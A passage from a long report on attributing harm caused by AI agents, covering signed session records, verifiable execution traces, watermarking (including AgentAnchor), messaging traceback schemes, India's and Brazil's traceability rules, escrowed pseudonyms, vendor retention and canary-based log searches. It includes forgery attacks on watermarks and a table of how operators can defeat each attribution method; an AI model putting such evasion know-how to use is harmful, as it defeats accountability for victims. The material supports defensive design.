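These records expose far more than a tag does. They can contain passwords, customers' data and inferences about people's health. One signature covers the whole record, so Ben would need all of it to check the signature on the part that concerns him. The draft recommends redaction rules for sensitive content, though anything removed before signing is also unavailable as evidence. It also recommends keeping records for at least 12 months to satisfy most of the regulations it reviews. To reconcile this with privacy, it suggests deleting the personal content and keeping only cryptographic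 commitments to it, which is close to the stored-tag design. The draft gives no measurements of storage or delay. A companion draft submitted to the IETF links the records to vCon, a format for recorded conversations that keeps track of the participants and their consent.

### Proof without the vendor's help

Signed responses depend on vendors agreeing to sign them. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prove what a model returned without the vendor's cooperation. VET, short for Verifiable Execution Traces, is meant to stop the host (whoever runs the agent's software) from passing off its own decisions as the agent's, as developers have already done for financial gain.

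The host publishes an Agent Identity Document that lists the agent's model, its tools and the method for checking each one. For calls to a vendor's model, the main method is a Web Proof. With an ordinary encrypted web connection, only the two computers at its ends can verify what was sent, so the host could later show others an invented response. With a Web Proof, the host sets up the connection jointly with an independent notary. Neither can complete it alone, but only the host can read the conversation. Afterwards the notary signs a commitment to the transcript, and the host can reveal selected parts, such as the model's answer, while hiding the prompt and its account key.

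Notarising a call adds a noticeable delay. With a 500-byte request to Claude Haiku 4.5 and a 1 KB response, Grigor and colleagues found that a direct call took 1.8 seconds and a notarised one about 2.5 seconds. By the 32nd message of a conversation, a notarised call took 6.6 seconds, because each request resends the whole conversation. Across the five models they tested, the first notarised message took 1.2 to 1.8 times as long as a direct call, and the 32nd took 1.9 to 7.9 times as long. The public notary they used also accepted only 4 KB of outgoing data per session, which is too little for many agents' instructions. Proving the model's computation would be far slower. They cite about 15 seconds for a network with 61,000 parameters, and a modern language model has roughly a million times as many.

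They also built a trading agent that submits a proof with each decision. Each notarised decision took 5.8 seconds on average, which hardly matters for an agent that trades occasionally.

A valid proof shows that a particular server returned a particular response, provided the notary is honest and nobody has stolen its signing key. The host can still withhold proofs or present old ones as new. VET is therefore a poor fit for attributing abuse. It stops a host from claiming outputs that its agent never produced, but an abusive operator who wants to deny real outputs can simply not make a proof. A trading venue could close this gap by rejecting unproved trades, but the proof would still identify the agent's published configuration, not the account that paid for the agent. Someone would have to ask the vendor to link the two.

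### A ledger that nobody has to store

Song and Shahabi start from what a perfect answer would look like. Imagine a ledger of every prompt x and response u that a vendor's model has ever handled. For each pair, a rule R selects the pieces of the response that count as the vendor's. A piece of text y is then attributable to the vendor exactly when

y ∈ R(x₁, u₁) ∪ R(x₂, u₂) ∪ … ∪ R(xₘ, uₘ).

The ledger's rule defines what counts as a detector's mistake. A false positive is a text that the detector accepts but the rule rejects, and a false negative is the reverse. The rule can also allow a limited number of edits.

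No vendor could sensibly run such a ledger for the public. The vendor would be liable for leaks, break its promises to zero-retention customers, and have to update and share the log constantly. The stored-tag table is a compressed version of this ledger, which solves the storage problem but not the guessing problem.

Watermarking is meant to give the same answers without a ledger. A language model chooses each token, or piece of a word, partly at random. The vendor replaces that randomness with a pattern that is generated from a secret key and looks random to anyone without the key. When someone reports a text, the vendor tests it for the pattern. The vendor chooses the key before the first conversation and never has to store what anyone writes.

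Song and Shahabi prove that an existing construction can match the ideal ledger, even after some edits, for a toy model that outputs random bits. The construction doesn't match the ledger for ordinary language models, because an attacker can ask the model for random bits and then change more of them than the ledger's rule permits but fewer than the detector tolerates. The detector then accepts the altered text, a false positive. Song and Shahabi also describe a version that hides a digital signature of each block of text in the next block. Nobody can forge the signature, even with the public key, but a single edit to the signed block breaks it, as with the stored tag. They conjecture that a signature could tolerate small edits, but leave the construction to future work. Their results are theoretical, and they don't measure overhead.

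Their rule for copied text shows how ownership and abuse attribution differ. They require that text someone chose in advance almost never count as the vendor's, so that nobody can use a "copy:" prompt to plant a page of *The Hobbit* in the ledger. This protects Ann from Ben's planted threat. But it also protects an operator who writes a threat and tells an agent to send it word for word, because the model only copied it. Ben wants to find that operator's account no matter who composed the threat. An abuse investigator would need to record copied text too, and then check the prompt for its source.

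A vendor-wide watermark also identifies only the vendor. Finding the session would require a separate key for each account or a session number hidden in the pattern. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses separate keys to work out which of several agents wrote each part of a shared document. An auditor with a registry of the keys scores short stretches of the text against each one and looks for the points where the best match changes. The method needs no logs and is meant for text that people have copied into reports or emails, but it assumes that every agent honestly applies its own watermark.

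### Watermarks in what an agent does

An agent that clicks through a shopping site may write little text, so a behavioural watermark puts the signal into the agent's choice of actions. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Rahaman, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, AgentAnchor.

AgentAnchor encodes the owner's eight-bit identification number in the agent's choices of action. At each step, the agent's model assigns a probability to every available action. AgentAnchor computes a key from a secret, a public session identifier and a rough classification of what the agent has just seen, and uses it to divide the actions into two groups. It then makes one group more likely, depending on the owner's number, so a long enough series of choices reveals that number. To check a log, a verifier who knows the secret repeats the calculation and compares the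 result with those from about one or two thousand random keys. If the real key's result doesn't stand out clearly, the verifier gives no answer.

The session identifier is meant to prevent forgery. Rahaman and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers learned the rules of text watermarks for under $50 and then faked them with an average success rate above 80%. In their own test, an attacker studied 200 watermarked logs from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and then rewrote 50 unmarked logs to imitate the owner. The verifier attributed 21 of the 50 forgeries to the owner when the key had no session identifier, and none when each session had a fresh one, although one forgery passed a weaker test that checks only whether a log fits a named owner. When the attacker had already seen logs from the same sessions, 25 forgeries succeeded.

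On genuine logs, the verifier correctly identified the owner in 42 of 50 ALFWorld sessions and 13 of 30 sessions on a simulated shopping site, and it named no wrong owner in either test. When it pooled five sessions at a time, it identified the owner of every group. The method therefore looks more promising for tracing an agent that misbehaves repeatedly than for tracing a single incident.

AgentAnchor fails if someone removes the session identifier from the log. With the identifier removed, the verifier identified nobody, even from pooled sessions. Rahaman and colleagues suggest that a marketplace or gateway could issue the identifier at the start of each session and keep its own copy, so that an operator couldn't change it unnoticed. The check also needs a structured log with the probability of each available action, and Ben has no such log. The watermark itself changes what the agent does.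 At the strength they tested, it can turn an even split between the two groups into odds of roughly 91 to 9. Rahaman and colleagues don't claim that a watermarked agent does its job as well as one without a watermark.

The designs compare as follows.

| Design | Measured cost | What a successful check proves | How an operator can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored tag (illustration) | None; estimated at 1 TB for 30 days | A session produced this exact text | Edit the text |
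| Signed response | None given | The vendor's system returned this output | Strip the signature |
| Signed session record, Birkholz and colleagues | None given | The signer vouched for this record | Withhold or falsify the record |
| VET, Grigor and colleagues | First message takes 1.2 to 1.8 times as long; 32nd takes 1.9 to 7.9 times | A named server returned this response | Make no proof |
| Watermark as a ledger, Song and Shahabi | None; theory only | The text came from this vendor's model | Paraphrase the text |
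| AgentAnchor, Rahaman and colleagues | Altered choices of action; no delay reported | The log carries this owner's mark | Remove the session identifier |

An operator who wants to evade attribution can defeat all of these methods unless the recipient refuses to deal with agents that lack a valid mark. The methods are more useful when operators don't know their agents are causing harm.

### What a public signature gives away

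Suppose a thief copies Ann's conversations with an AI model from her laptop, including questions about her health. If the vendor has signed every response, a newspaper, an employer or a blackmailer can confirm that the conversations are genuine, and Ann can no longer credibly claim that the thief made them up. Email already has this problem. Mail servers sign outgoing messages to combat forgery, and journalists have used the signatures to authenticate leaked emails.

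With a tag that only the vendor can check, a thief would have to ask the vendor, which can refuse, demand a court order and keep a record of who asked. The vendor can also stop answering after 30 days by deleting the table, but it can't withdraw a signature.

Signed records can reveal other information too. Birkholz and colleagues warn that if Ann shows the same signed record to two companies, they can compare signatures and discover that it is the same session. In their format, the session identifier, the vendor's name and the start time remain readable even when the rest of the record is encrypted. A short prompt is also easy to guess from its signed hash, unless the vendor adds a random value before hashing.

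A vendor could restore some deniability by publishing its old signing keys after, say, 60 days. From then on anyone could forge an old signature, so a leaked one would prove little. Investigators would have to collect and register their evidence before the keys were published, and victims who discovered the harm later could not rely on the signatures as evidence.

The argument for public signatures is that a private tag makes everyone depend on the vendor's honesty. A vendor that might be liable for the harm has a reason to report that it found no match, and in the Hugging Face case the vendor was also the operator. A signature would let the affected party prove the link even if the vendor objected. Without signatures, the vendor could still publish a hash of each day's table of tags, which would reveal nothing about any session but would make later deletions detectable. A court-appointed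 expert could then check the table against the published hash, though this wouldn't reveal a row that the vendor had left out before publishing the hash.

A private tag with that kind of outside check seems better for a case like Ben's, because he needs to convince the vendor and perhaps a court, and the public doesn't need to verify Ann's conversations. Signatures make more sense for a marketplace that has to check thousands of requests a minute, and each signature could cover a single request and expire within minutes.

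## Trace everything to its source: originator rules and agent identifiers

A franked report identifies only the last sender, so if Ben reports a forwarded rumour, the person who made it up stays hidden. Some governments want messaging services to close this gap by finding the first sender. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) gave its reasons in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2021), citing viral messages that had led to riots and lynchings, and images of rape and child sexual abuse. The ministry also argues that a service that forbids certain content in its terms of use should be able to find out who is sharing it.

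### India's rule 4(2)

Rule 4(2) of India's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* requires certain messaging companies to be able to identify the "first originator" of a message when they receive a valid order. The rule took effect on May 26, 2021, and applies to social media companies that mainly provide messaging and have at least five million registered users in India. A company that doesn't comply loses its legal protection from liability for what its users post.

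A court can issue the order, and so can the "competent authority" under India's interception rules, normally the senior civil servant in the national or a state home department. A judge therefore need not be involved. The order has to come with an electronic copy of the message, and it must concern one of these kinds of offence:

- offences against India's sovereignty, the security of the state, friendly relations with other countries or public order, or incitement to them
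- offences involving rape, sexually explicit material or child sexual abuse material.

The rule also mentions a prison term of at least five years, though it's not entirely clear from the wording whether that applies to the whole list. Nobody may issue an order if less intrusive means would identify the originator. The company doesn't have to hand over the contents of any message or information about other users.

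If the first sender is abroad, the rule treats the first person to send the message within India as the originator. So if Ann, in Mumbai, forwards a rumour that her cousin in Dubai sent her, she could be the "first originator" even though she didn't write it.

These safeguards limit when the government can ask, but the company still has to make every message traceable when it is sent, because nobody knows which ones a court will ask about later. WhatsApp, which has challenged the rule in court, argues that traceability breaks end-to-end encryption, as *On the Feasibility of Secure Traceability in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* recounts. Kamara and colleagues agree, because the company would learn who first sent a message even if neither that person nor anyone they wrote to had reported it.

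### Hashes and tags

MeitY says the rule doesn't weaken encryption, and suggests that companies use hashes. Ann's app would hash each message before encrypting it, and the company would store the hash with her account. If the police brought a copy of a message, the company would hash the copy and look for the earliest match. MeitY lets companies choose another method.

The encryption would stay intact, but WhatsApp could search the hashes for a political slogan, just as an AI vendor could search a table of output tags. The vendor has already seen the text, whereas WhatsApp would gain a new ability. Adding a comma to a rumour would also create a new "first originator".

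The other proposal was to attach the originator's encrypted identity to each message so that it travels with every forward. V. Kamakoti, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, proposed a version of this to the Madras High Court in 2019. If this identity tag is outside the encrypted message, a company that holds the tag's key can read it every time someone forwards the message, but if it is inside, a modified app can replace Ann's name with Ben's. Kamara and colleagues considered both Indian proposals impractical and the idea of an "originator" ambiguous.

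### Brazil's mass-forwarding records

Brazil's Senate tried to limit tracing to messages that had already spread widely. Bill 2630, often called the "fake news bill", passed the Senate in June 2020 and required messaging services to keep records of mass forwarding for three months. A message counted as mass-forwarded if more than five users sent it to groups or broadcast lists within 15 days. The records had to show who had forwarded it, when, and how many people received it. Only a court could order access to the records, for use in prosecuting the mass forwarding of illegal content. Services had to destroy the records of messages that reached fewer than 1,000 people.

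The thresholds would have protected less than they seem to. When Ann forwards a message, the service can't know whether it will reach 1,000 people a week later, so it would have to record every such forward and delete most of the records afterwards. An encrypted service would also need a way to recognise that two encrypted messages had the same contents. Kamara and colleagues objected to how much data services would have to keep.

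The clause never became law. A working group in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, dropped the blanket retention duty in 2021. The Chamber postponed a vote on the wider bill in May 2023, and in April 2024 its president, Arthur Lira, set the text aside and announced a new group to start again.

### Traceback

Cryptographers have looked for ways to find a message's first sender without giving the platform a searchable table. *Traceback for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (Tyagi, Miers and Ristenpart, 2019) proposes that the platform store a chain of encrypted pointers, which it can follow only after someone reports a message. Suppose Ann writes a message m to Ben, who forwards it to Cara.

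1. Ann's app picks a random key k₁ and sends it to Ben inside the encrypted message. It also picks a dummy key k₀, which marks the start of the chain.
2. The platform stores a row with two values from Ann's app: a keyed hash of the message, F(k₁, m), and a pointer, Enc(k₁, k₀), which is the dummy key encrypted with k₁.
3. When Ben forwards the message, his app picks a new key k₂ and sends it to Cara. The platform stores F(k₂, m) and Enc(k₂, k₁).
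4. Cara reports the message by sending the platform m and k₂. The platform computes F(k₂, m), finds Ben's row and decrypts the pointer to get k₁.
5. It then computes F(k₁, m), finds Ann's row and gets k₀. No row matches F(k₀, m), so the chain began with Ann.

Before the report, the platform doesn't have the users' keys, and it alone has the pointers. The platform can't test a guessed slogan against the table because each row uses a different key. Ben can break the chain by putting a random key in his pointer, but then the trace stops at him and he appears to be the source.

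The apps take under 50 microseconds to create and check the values, and the platform takes under 100 microseconds for each step of a trace. Storage is a larger burden than computation. Tyagi and colleagues estimate about 2 TB a month for a service that carries a billion messages a day, or about 67 bytes a message.

However, a trace exposes every link between Cara and Ann. Kamara and colleagues point out that someone 1,000 links down the chain could expose the 999 people before them with one report. A more elaborate version also follows the pointers forwards and reveals everyone who received the message, so that the platform can warn them if it was false. Tyagi and colleagues caution that people could use tracing to silence socially valuable messages, and suggest allowing a trace only after a certain number of reports or a moderator's decision.

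### Source tracking

A government that wants only the first sender doesn't need the names in between. Peale, Eskandarian and Boneh (2021), in *Secure Complaint-Enabled Source-Tracking for Encrypted Messaging*, reveal the source alone and store nothing on the platform. Their faster scheme is a secure form of India's tagging idea:

1. Ann's app sends the platform a commitment to her message alongside the encrypted text.
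2. The platform encrypts Ann's identity and the time with a key that only it holds. It signs the result together with the commitment and passes everything to Ben, whose app checks it.
3. When Ben forwards the message, his app puts this whole package inside the encrypted part. It also gives the platform a commitment to an empty message, so that the platform can't tell a forward from a new message.
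4. If Cara reports the message, she sends the platform the text and the package. The platform checks its own signature and decrypts Ann's name.

The signature stops Ben from substituting another name, and the platform can't read the package in transit because it is hidden inside the encrypted message. If a journalist reports to the platform a false story that a source forwarded to her, traceback would reveal both the source and the story's first sender, while source tracking would reveal only the first sender.

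Sending a message requires 256 extra bytes and receiving one requires 320. The platform spends 20 microseconds on each message. At WhatsApp's 2020 volume of about 100 billion messages a day, that would keep roughly 23 processor cores busy around the clock. Peale and colleagues count 36 bytes for each traceback entry, so traceback would need 3.6 TB of new storage a day at that volume. Tyagi and colleagues' own estimate implies nearly 7 TB a day.

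The faster scheme has a small leak, in that someone who receives two copies of the same text can tell whether they came from the same original message. An insider at the messaging company could send a document to ten people in separate messages and, if somebody reported a copy, work out which of the ten had passed it on. Peale and colleagues' slower scheme prevents this by changing the package's appearance at each forward, but it takes about 4 milliseconds of the platform's computing time per message, which would require about 4,700 cores at WhatsApp's volume.

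### Hecate and FACTS

Traceback and source tracking work only if the platform knows who is sending each message. Issa, Alhaddad and Varia's *Hecate* (2022) brings source tracking to services like Signal that try to avoid learning this. According to the documentation for Ra1issa's *Hecate*, the scheme's public code library, a moderator separate from the platform issues tokens in advance. Each of Ann's tokens contains her identity, encrypted so that only the moderator can read it, and a one-time signing key. When Ann writes a message, her app uses up a token and hides the signed result inside the encrypted part. Forwarders pass it on unchanged. If Cara reports the message, the moderator learns that Ann wrote it but not who forwarded it.

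The platform stores no tracing records, and the design is faster than the first asymmetric franking scheme. But Ann has to identify herself to the moderator to collect tokens, so a service that had avoided identifying its senders now depends on an organisation that knows who they are.

One report is enough to expose the source in all of these schemes. FACTS, which Liu, Roche and colleagues published in 2022, exposes the source only after many people have complained. It counts complaints in a shared table of zeros and ones, which *SoK* calls a "collaborative counting bloom filter". Each message corresponds to a scattered set of positions in the table. When Cara complains, her app changes one of those positions from 0 to 1. Many messages share each position, so the server can't tell which message she complained about. Once enough of a message's positions contain a 1, the next complaint reveals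 the message and its originator to the server.

The overlap also makes the count approximate. Liu, Roche and colleagues limit how much any one user can affect the count, and report that the system can handle millions of complaints a day. The threshold protects a leaked document that annoys only a few people, but a threshold of 1,000 gives little protection against a government with 1,000 loyal supporters. Someone who blackmails Ben privately will never reach the threshold.

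| Scheme | What someone has to store | Who learns what after a report | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash table, MeitY | Company: a hash of every message | Company can search for any known text, even without a report | None given |
| Traceback, Tyagi and colleagues | Platform: a row for every message | Platform learns the source and every forwarder on the path | 2 TB a month per billion daily messages |
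| Source tracking, Peale and colleagues | Phones: 128 bytes a message | Platform learns the source | 20 microseconds of server time a message |
| *Hecate* | Phones: tokens and message tags | Moderator learns the source | Faster than the first asymmetric franking scheme |
| FACTS | Server: a shared table of complaints | Server learns the message and source once enough people complain | Handles millions of complaints a day |

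None of the four cryptographic schemes clearly satisfies rule 4(2). An Indian order comes with a copy of the message, but traceback also needs a key from a recipient's phone, and source tracking and Hecate need the hidden package. If the police have only the text, the company can't trace the message. This protects privacy, because an official can't start a trace from the words of a slogan alone. But a government that wants to trace any message it finds may see this limit as a refusal to comply.

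The schemes also require a good deal of trust in whoever runs them. Branco, Green and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Trace Viral Content in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* that earlier tracing systems either fail to protect against a malicious server or trace only content that someone has already banned. Their own solution relies on strong cryptographic assumptions.

### From first senders to agent identifiers

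Source tracking follows a message when users pass it on with the app's "forward" button. A user who retypes the message becomes its source, as Peale and colleagues acknowledge. An AI agent effectively retypes everything, because it reads a message and writes a new one, so a chain of three agents would probably contain three "first senders". Proposals for agents mostly identify who is acting rather than where the words came from.

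In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system its own identifier. Anyone who deals with the instance could use the identifier to look up facts such as which system it is and whether it has a history of incidents. In later work, Chan and other co-authors treated linking an agent to a legally responsible person or company as a separate step, which they called identity binding. The distinction matters for privacy because a shop may need to know that 50 orders came from the same agent without needing to know who owns it.

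Web Bot Auth is a simple way for websites to check an agent's identifier. Engineers at Cloudflare, which runs security services for websites, promoted it in 2025, and the IETF set up a working group to standardise it. The company that runs an agent service publishes a public key at a known web address. The agent then adds three lines to each request. One gives the location of the key, another gives what the signature covers and when it expires, and the third contains the signature. The website fetches the key once and can then check every request. OpenAI has used this kind of signature for its ChatGPT agent.

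The signature normally identifies the agent service, not the customer, so Ann's agent looks the same as the agents of the service's other customers. Its basic form covers only the website's address and a few technical details, not what the agent ordered.

Signed requests would have helped Hugging Face only if the attacking agents had used them. The agents attacked from a third party's machine, where nothing would have added OpenAI's signature. Hugging Face could have refused all unsigned automated traffic, but that would have blocked many ordinary users' scripts too.

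### Identifiers in AI-generated content

Governments have started to require something similar for AI-generated media. MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) took effect on February 20 and cover realistic synthetic audio, images and video. A company whose tools can make such content must label it and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. It may not let users remove the label or the identifier.

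The identifier must identify the company's "computer resource", meaning the tool that made the content, not the person who used it. Other parts of the rules can be used to identify that person. The amendments extend rule 4(2) to synthetic content, so an authority can order a messaging service to find the first sender of a deepfake. Companies must also warn users that if they break the rules, their identity can be disclosed to a victim, or to someone acting for the victim, if other law allows it. This goes further than rule 4(2), under which only the authorities can ask for a name.

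The rules do little about agents that write. According to *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026), a commentary by the law firm JSA, text-only output probably falls outside them unless it creates a false document or record. An earlier draft, from October 2025, was not limited to audio and video. The final version would require an identifier on a cloned recording of Ben's boss asking for money, but not on a blackmail email. MeitY has since proposed further changes to strengthen compliance with its advisories and directions. Its *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026) set an April 14 deadline for comments.

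Other governments differ on what to mark and what the mark should contain. China's rules, in force since September 2025, require hidden labels in AI-generated text as well as in images, audio and video, according to Starling Lab's *Data Integrity in the AI Era* (2026). California's rules, due to start on August 2, 2026, go further than India's on the identifier. Each piece of content must carry the developer's name, the system's name and version, the time, and a unique identifier, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag*. If the developer records which session produced each identifier, a victim with the original file can trace it directly to an account, though a screenshot would usually lose the metadata needed to do this.

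### A pseudonym that escrow holders can open

An operator could instead use a pseudonym that websites can recognise. Only an escrow holder, an independent party with the right key, could connect it to a name. Cryptographers have studied a related technique, group signatures, since 1991. The following example is hypothetical.

Suppose a registrar has checked the documents of Ann's travel agency and given it a credential with the customer number 4182. Ann wants her AI agent to place orders on an online marketplace.

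1. The agent computes a pseudonym from a secret in the credential and the marketplace's name. The pseudonym stays the same whenever the agent visits this marketplace but is different on every other site.
2. The agent encrypts 4182 with the escrow holders' public key. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the marketplace that the encrypted number comes from a genuine credential without revealing the number.
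3. The marketplace checks the proof, accepts the agent's signed orders and stores the encrypted number with them.
4. If the orders turn out to be fraudulent, the marketplace bans the pseudonym immediately. It then sends the evidence to three escrow holders, perhaps a court, a consumer organisation and a privacy regulator.
5. If two of the three agree, they decrypt the number, and the registrar looks up whose it is.

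The two-of-three rule relies on simple algebra. Suppose the private key is 7. The designer hides it in the line y = 7 + 3x, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. At x = 1, 2 and 3, this gives the values 10, 2 and 5, and each holder gets one of them. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because for every possible key some line passes through that holder's point. But the holders of 10 and 2 can compute 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, and the remainder after dividing by 11 is 7, the key. A real key would be about 77 digits long. The holders could each apply their part to the encrypted number, so that nobody had the whole key.

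In a close parallel from encrypted messaging, *Committee Moderation on Encrypted Messaging Platforms* (Pattison and Hopper, 2023) extends Hecate so that a group of moderators must agree before they can reveal who sent a reported message. That protects users from a single corrupt or careless moderator, but it doesn't help if the moderators all answer to the same government. The same is true of escrow holders. Two holders could also decrypt numbers without Ann or the marketplace knowing. The system would need at least a public count of decryptions and a duty to tell Ann once an investigation is over.

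Escrowed pseudonyms have one large advantage over asking a vendor, which is that they identify the operator whether the agent uses a hosted model or an open-weight one. A marketplace can therefore require them without excluding people who run their own models. They don't identify the session, so investigators who need to know what the agent was told to do still have to get the records from the vendor or from Ann. A thief using Ann's credential would also leave her number behind.

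### Identifying every operator, or only on demand

The main argument for identifying every operator all the time is speed. A marketplace that receives 50 fraudulent orders could immediately see whose agent placed them and call the owner. If operators are identified only on demand, someone has to notice the harm, find the right vendor or escrow holder, and wait for an answer. Visible names might also make operators more careful, and a victim could contact a careless operator directly without involving the police.

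But everyone would have to give up privacy so that websites could identify a few harmful operators. If one session in 100,000 causes harm, continuous identification exposes 99,999 harmless sessions for each harmful one. A permanent identifier would also let websites combine their logs. If Ann's agent booked a clinic appointment, read a trade union's advice page and applied for a job, each of the three websites could learn about the agent's visits to the other two. The logs would often fail to identify harmful operators, because a criminal can leave out the identifier, steal one or register under a false name.

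Identification on demand is less different than it sounds, however, because it still requires preparation. Traceback stores a row for every message, and an escrowed podonym puts an encrypted identity in every visit. India's government can also describe rule 4(2) as identification on demand, since each trace requires an order. It is therefore more useful to distinguish systems in which one party can quietly identify anyone from those in which several independent parties must agree and leave a record. MeitY's hash table is in the first group, as would be any system that let a vendor open its customers' pseudonyms alone.

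A reasonable compromise would be to identify the agent service every time and the operator only on demand. The name of a service with millions of customers reveals very little about Ann, but it lets a victim know whom to contact, which Hugging Face didn't know for several days. Stricter identification could be reasonable in markets where participants already have to prove their identity, such as securities trading. The compromise works less well for someone who runs an open-weight model on their own server, because that person is both the agent service and the operator. Signing requests with a key from their own website would identify them every time, so they would need an escrowed pseudonym to get the privacy that a large vendor's customers get automatically.

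## Keep records and search them on request

Escrowed pseudonyms identify operators only on websites that require them. A vendor that keeps readable records of its sessions for a few weeks can search them for a harmful agent afterwards, even if the operator never registered the agent and stripped every tag from its output. But the vendor holds a large store of private conversations that governments can order it to search. Defenders of this approach therefore want the vendor to delete records on a fixed schedule and search only the few relevant minutes of traffic.

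Investigators have already traced someone this way. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes a US child-exploitation case in which the administrator of several dark-web sites told an undercover investigator about using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies. The government then obtained a warrant for the account that had entered one specific prompt and received two long, specific responses, and OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet of data.

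Pfefferkorn thought this warrant was properly narrow, because it was very unlikely to match anyone else. She worried more about later "reverse prompt warrants" that ask for everyone who typed a certain phrase. Police made so many similar demands for Google's location data that Google stopped storing Android users' location history. The best argument against keeping records at all is probably that requests tend to multiply once investigators learn a company can answer them.

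### Anthropic's 30-day rule

A vendor can't search records it has promised not to keep. Until June 2026, some of Anthropic's business customers could use all its generally available models with zero data retention. That ended for its most capable models on June 9, when Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from these "Mythos-class" models for 30 days on every platform that offers them (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*, 2026). According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the 30-day rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements, and Anthropic doesn't train on the retained data. By November the rule covered six models, three versions each of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. Little changed for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

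Anthropic's reason is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Someone might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through, and each might look harmless alone. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also spread over many sessions and accounts. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic called the rule essential but predicted that it would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI was already testing a system meant to detect the same patterns without seeing customers' data.

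By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Eligible customers can also manage their own encryption keys and receive logs of who looked at their data.

Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Anthropic calls these cases rare but gives no figures. Anthropic's *Covered Models* (2026) states the rule more loosely, as "at least 30 days" with an exception for safety investigations. It's unclear how long Anthropic keeps flagged data. An older page, Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit*, gives up to two years for flagged consumer prompts and seven years for the scores that the safety classifiers assign,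 but those periods may have changed and may not apply to business customers.

Anthropic also makes an exception for eligible companies, which can use the Fable models with zero retention until Anthropic can offer them a system that keeps the records in storage they control.

Anthropic designed the rule to help it detect misuse, but the same records would also help outsiders trace an agent. Thirty days would have been long enough for Hugging Face, whose investigation joined up with OpenAI's about a week after the break-in, but too short for Parse, which learned in September about an attempt made in June. When customers use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, the retained data stays in that company's cloud, so an investigator might have to go to that company instead of Anthropic.

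### The canary protocol

Nobody can read a month of a large vendor's logs, so investigators need a way to describe the session they are looking for. They can use the canaries that Chocron and colleagues propose, which are distinctive signals planted in something the agent will read. To answer a message, an agent has to pass at least its substance to the model, so a canary is harder to remove than a tag on the output.

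They define two kinds of canary. A **lexical canary** is an exact sequence of characters, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message. A **semantic canary** is a feature of the content's meaning, style or structure, such as a caller's anger or the layout of a web page, and the vendor recognises it with a classifier.

Suppose a scam agent is messaging Ben, and the police take over his side of the conversation.

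1. **Inject.** The police list signals that would fit the conversation, secretly pick a few at random and work them into Ben's replies.
2. **Request.** They note that the agent received the replies at 14:05. They send every participating vendor the chosen signals, a time window such as 14:03 to 14:07, and the number of signals that must match. The margin allows for queues and for clocks that disagree.
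3. **Search.** Each vendor checks the model inputs of every session that was active in the window and counts the signals in each. The police see nothing from unrelated sessions.
4. **Return.** The vendor ranks the sessions that reach the required number and looks up their accounts. It can then act on an account itself or give the candidates to the police for further investigation.

The work a search takes depends on how many sessions were active in those four minutes, not on the size of the whole log. Chocron and colleagues timed searches for exact strings and found that the time grew in proportion to the number of sessions. Their largest test had 13,000 sessions, so the claim that the search would suit a vendor with millions is an extrapolation.

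Some agents can't be contacted on demand, so the police would have to guess where the agent will go next, plant canaries there and record when it reads them. If the agent is working through a company's staff directory, this could mean briefing the next few employees. A wrong guess produces no evidence, but no false match either.

Any passage the agent read can serve as a canary, even if nobody planted it for that purpose, provided it's long enough to be unique within the window. If Ben has kept his messages and the times he sent them, the police could search for them after the scam is over, as long as the vendor still has the log.

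### How many signals have to match

An angry caller is easy to recognise, but thousands of people may be angry with a chatbot at the same moment, so Chocron and colleagues look for combinations of signals. The police plant k signals, and a session matches if the vendor finds at least m of them.

Suppose the police plant five properties and each occurs naturally in 20% of sessions, independently of the others. The chance that an unrelated session contains at least four of them is

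5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0067,

or about 0.7%. If three are enough, the chance rises to 5.8%. A lower m therefore tolerates the loss of a signal or two but matches more innocent sessions. Real properties aren't independent, since an angry caller may also be more likely to write in short sentences, so the actual rate has to come from measurement.

The random choice also protects the method from an operator who knows how it works. With 30 possible properties there are 142,506 ways to pick five, and the operator doesn't know which five the police picked. Chocron and colleagues measured how often each candidate property occurs in 500 harmless items and discarded the rarest and most common ones, so that a planted property wouldn't stand out. They also chose properties that the agent needs for its task, because removing them should make the agent perform worse.

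### What the tests found

The tests covered three kinds of agent:

- **Conversation:** a small open-weight model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote 200,000 twelve-turn conversations across 41 everyday scenarios. About 180,000 served as unmarked examples. The researchers planted writing habits in the user's messages and detected them from the model's internal activity.
- **Web:** they planted canaries in 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and compared them with about 200,000 untouched pages, using a small text classifier.
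- **Cyber:** an agent built on Qwen 3.5-9B attempted 15 practice hacking challenges by reading web pages and server responses, with up to 20 turns for each attempt. The researchers measured false matches on 150 unmarked sessions.

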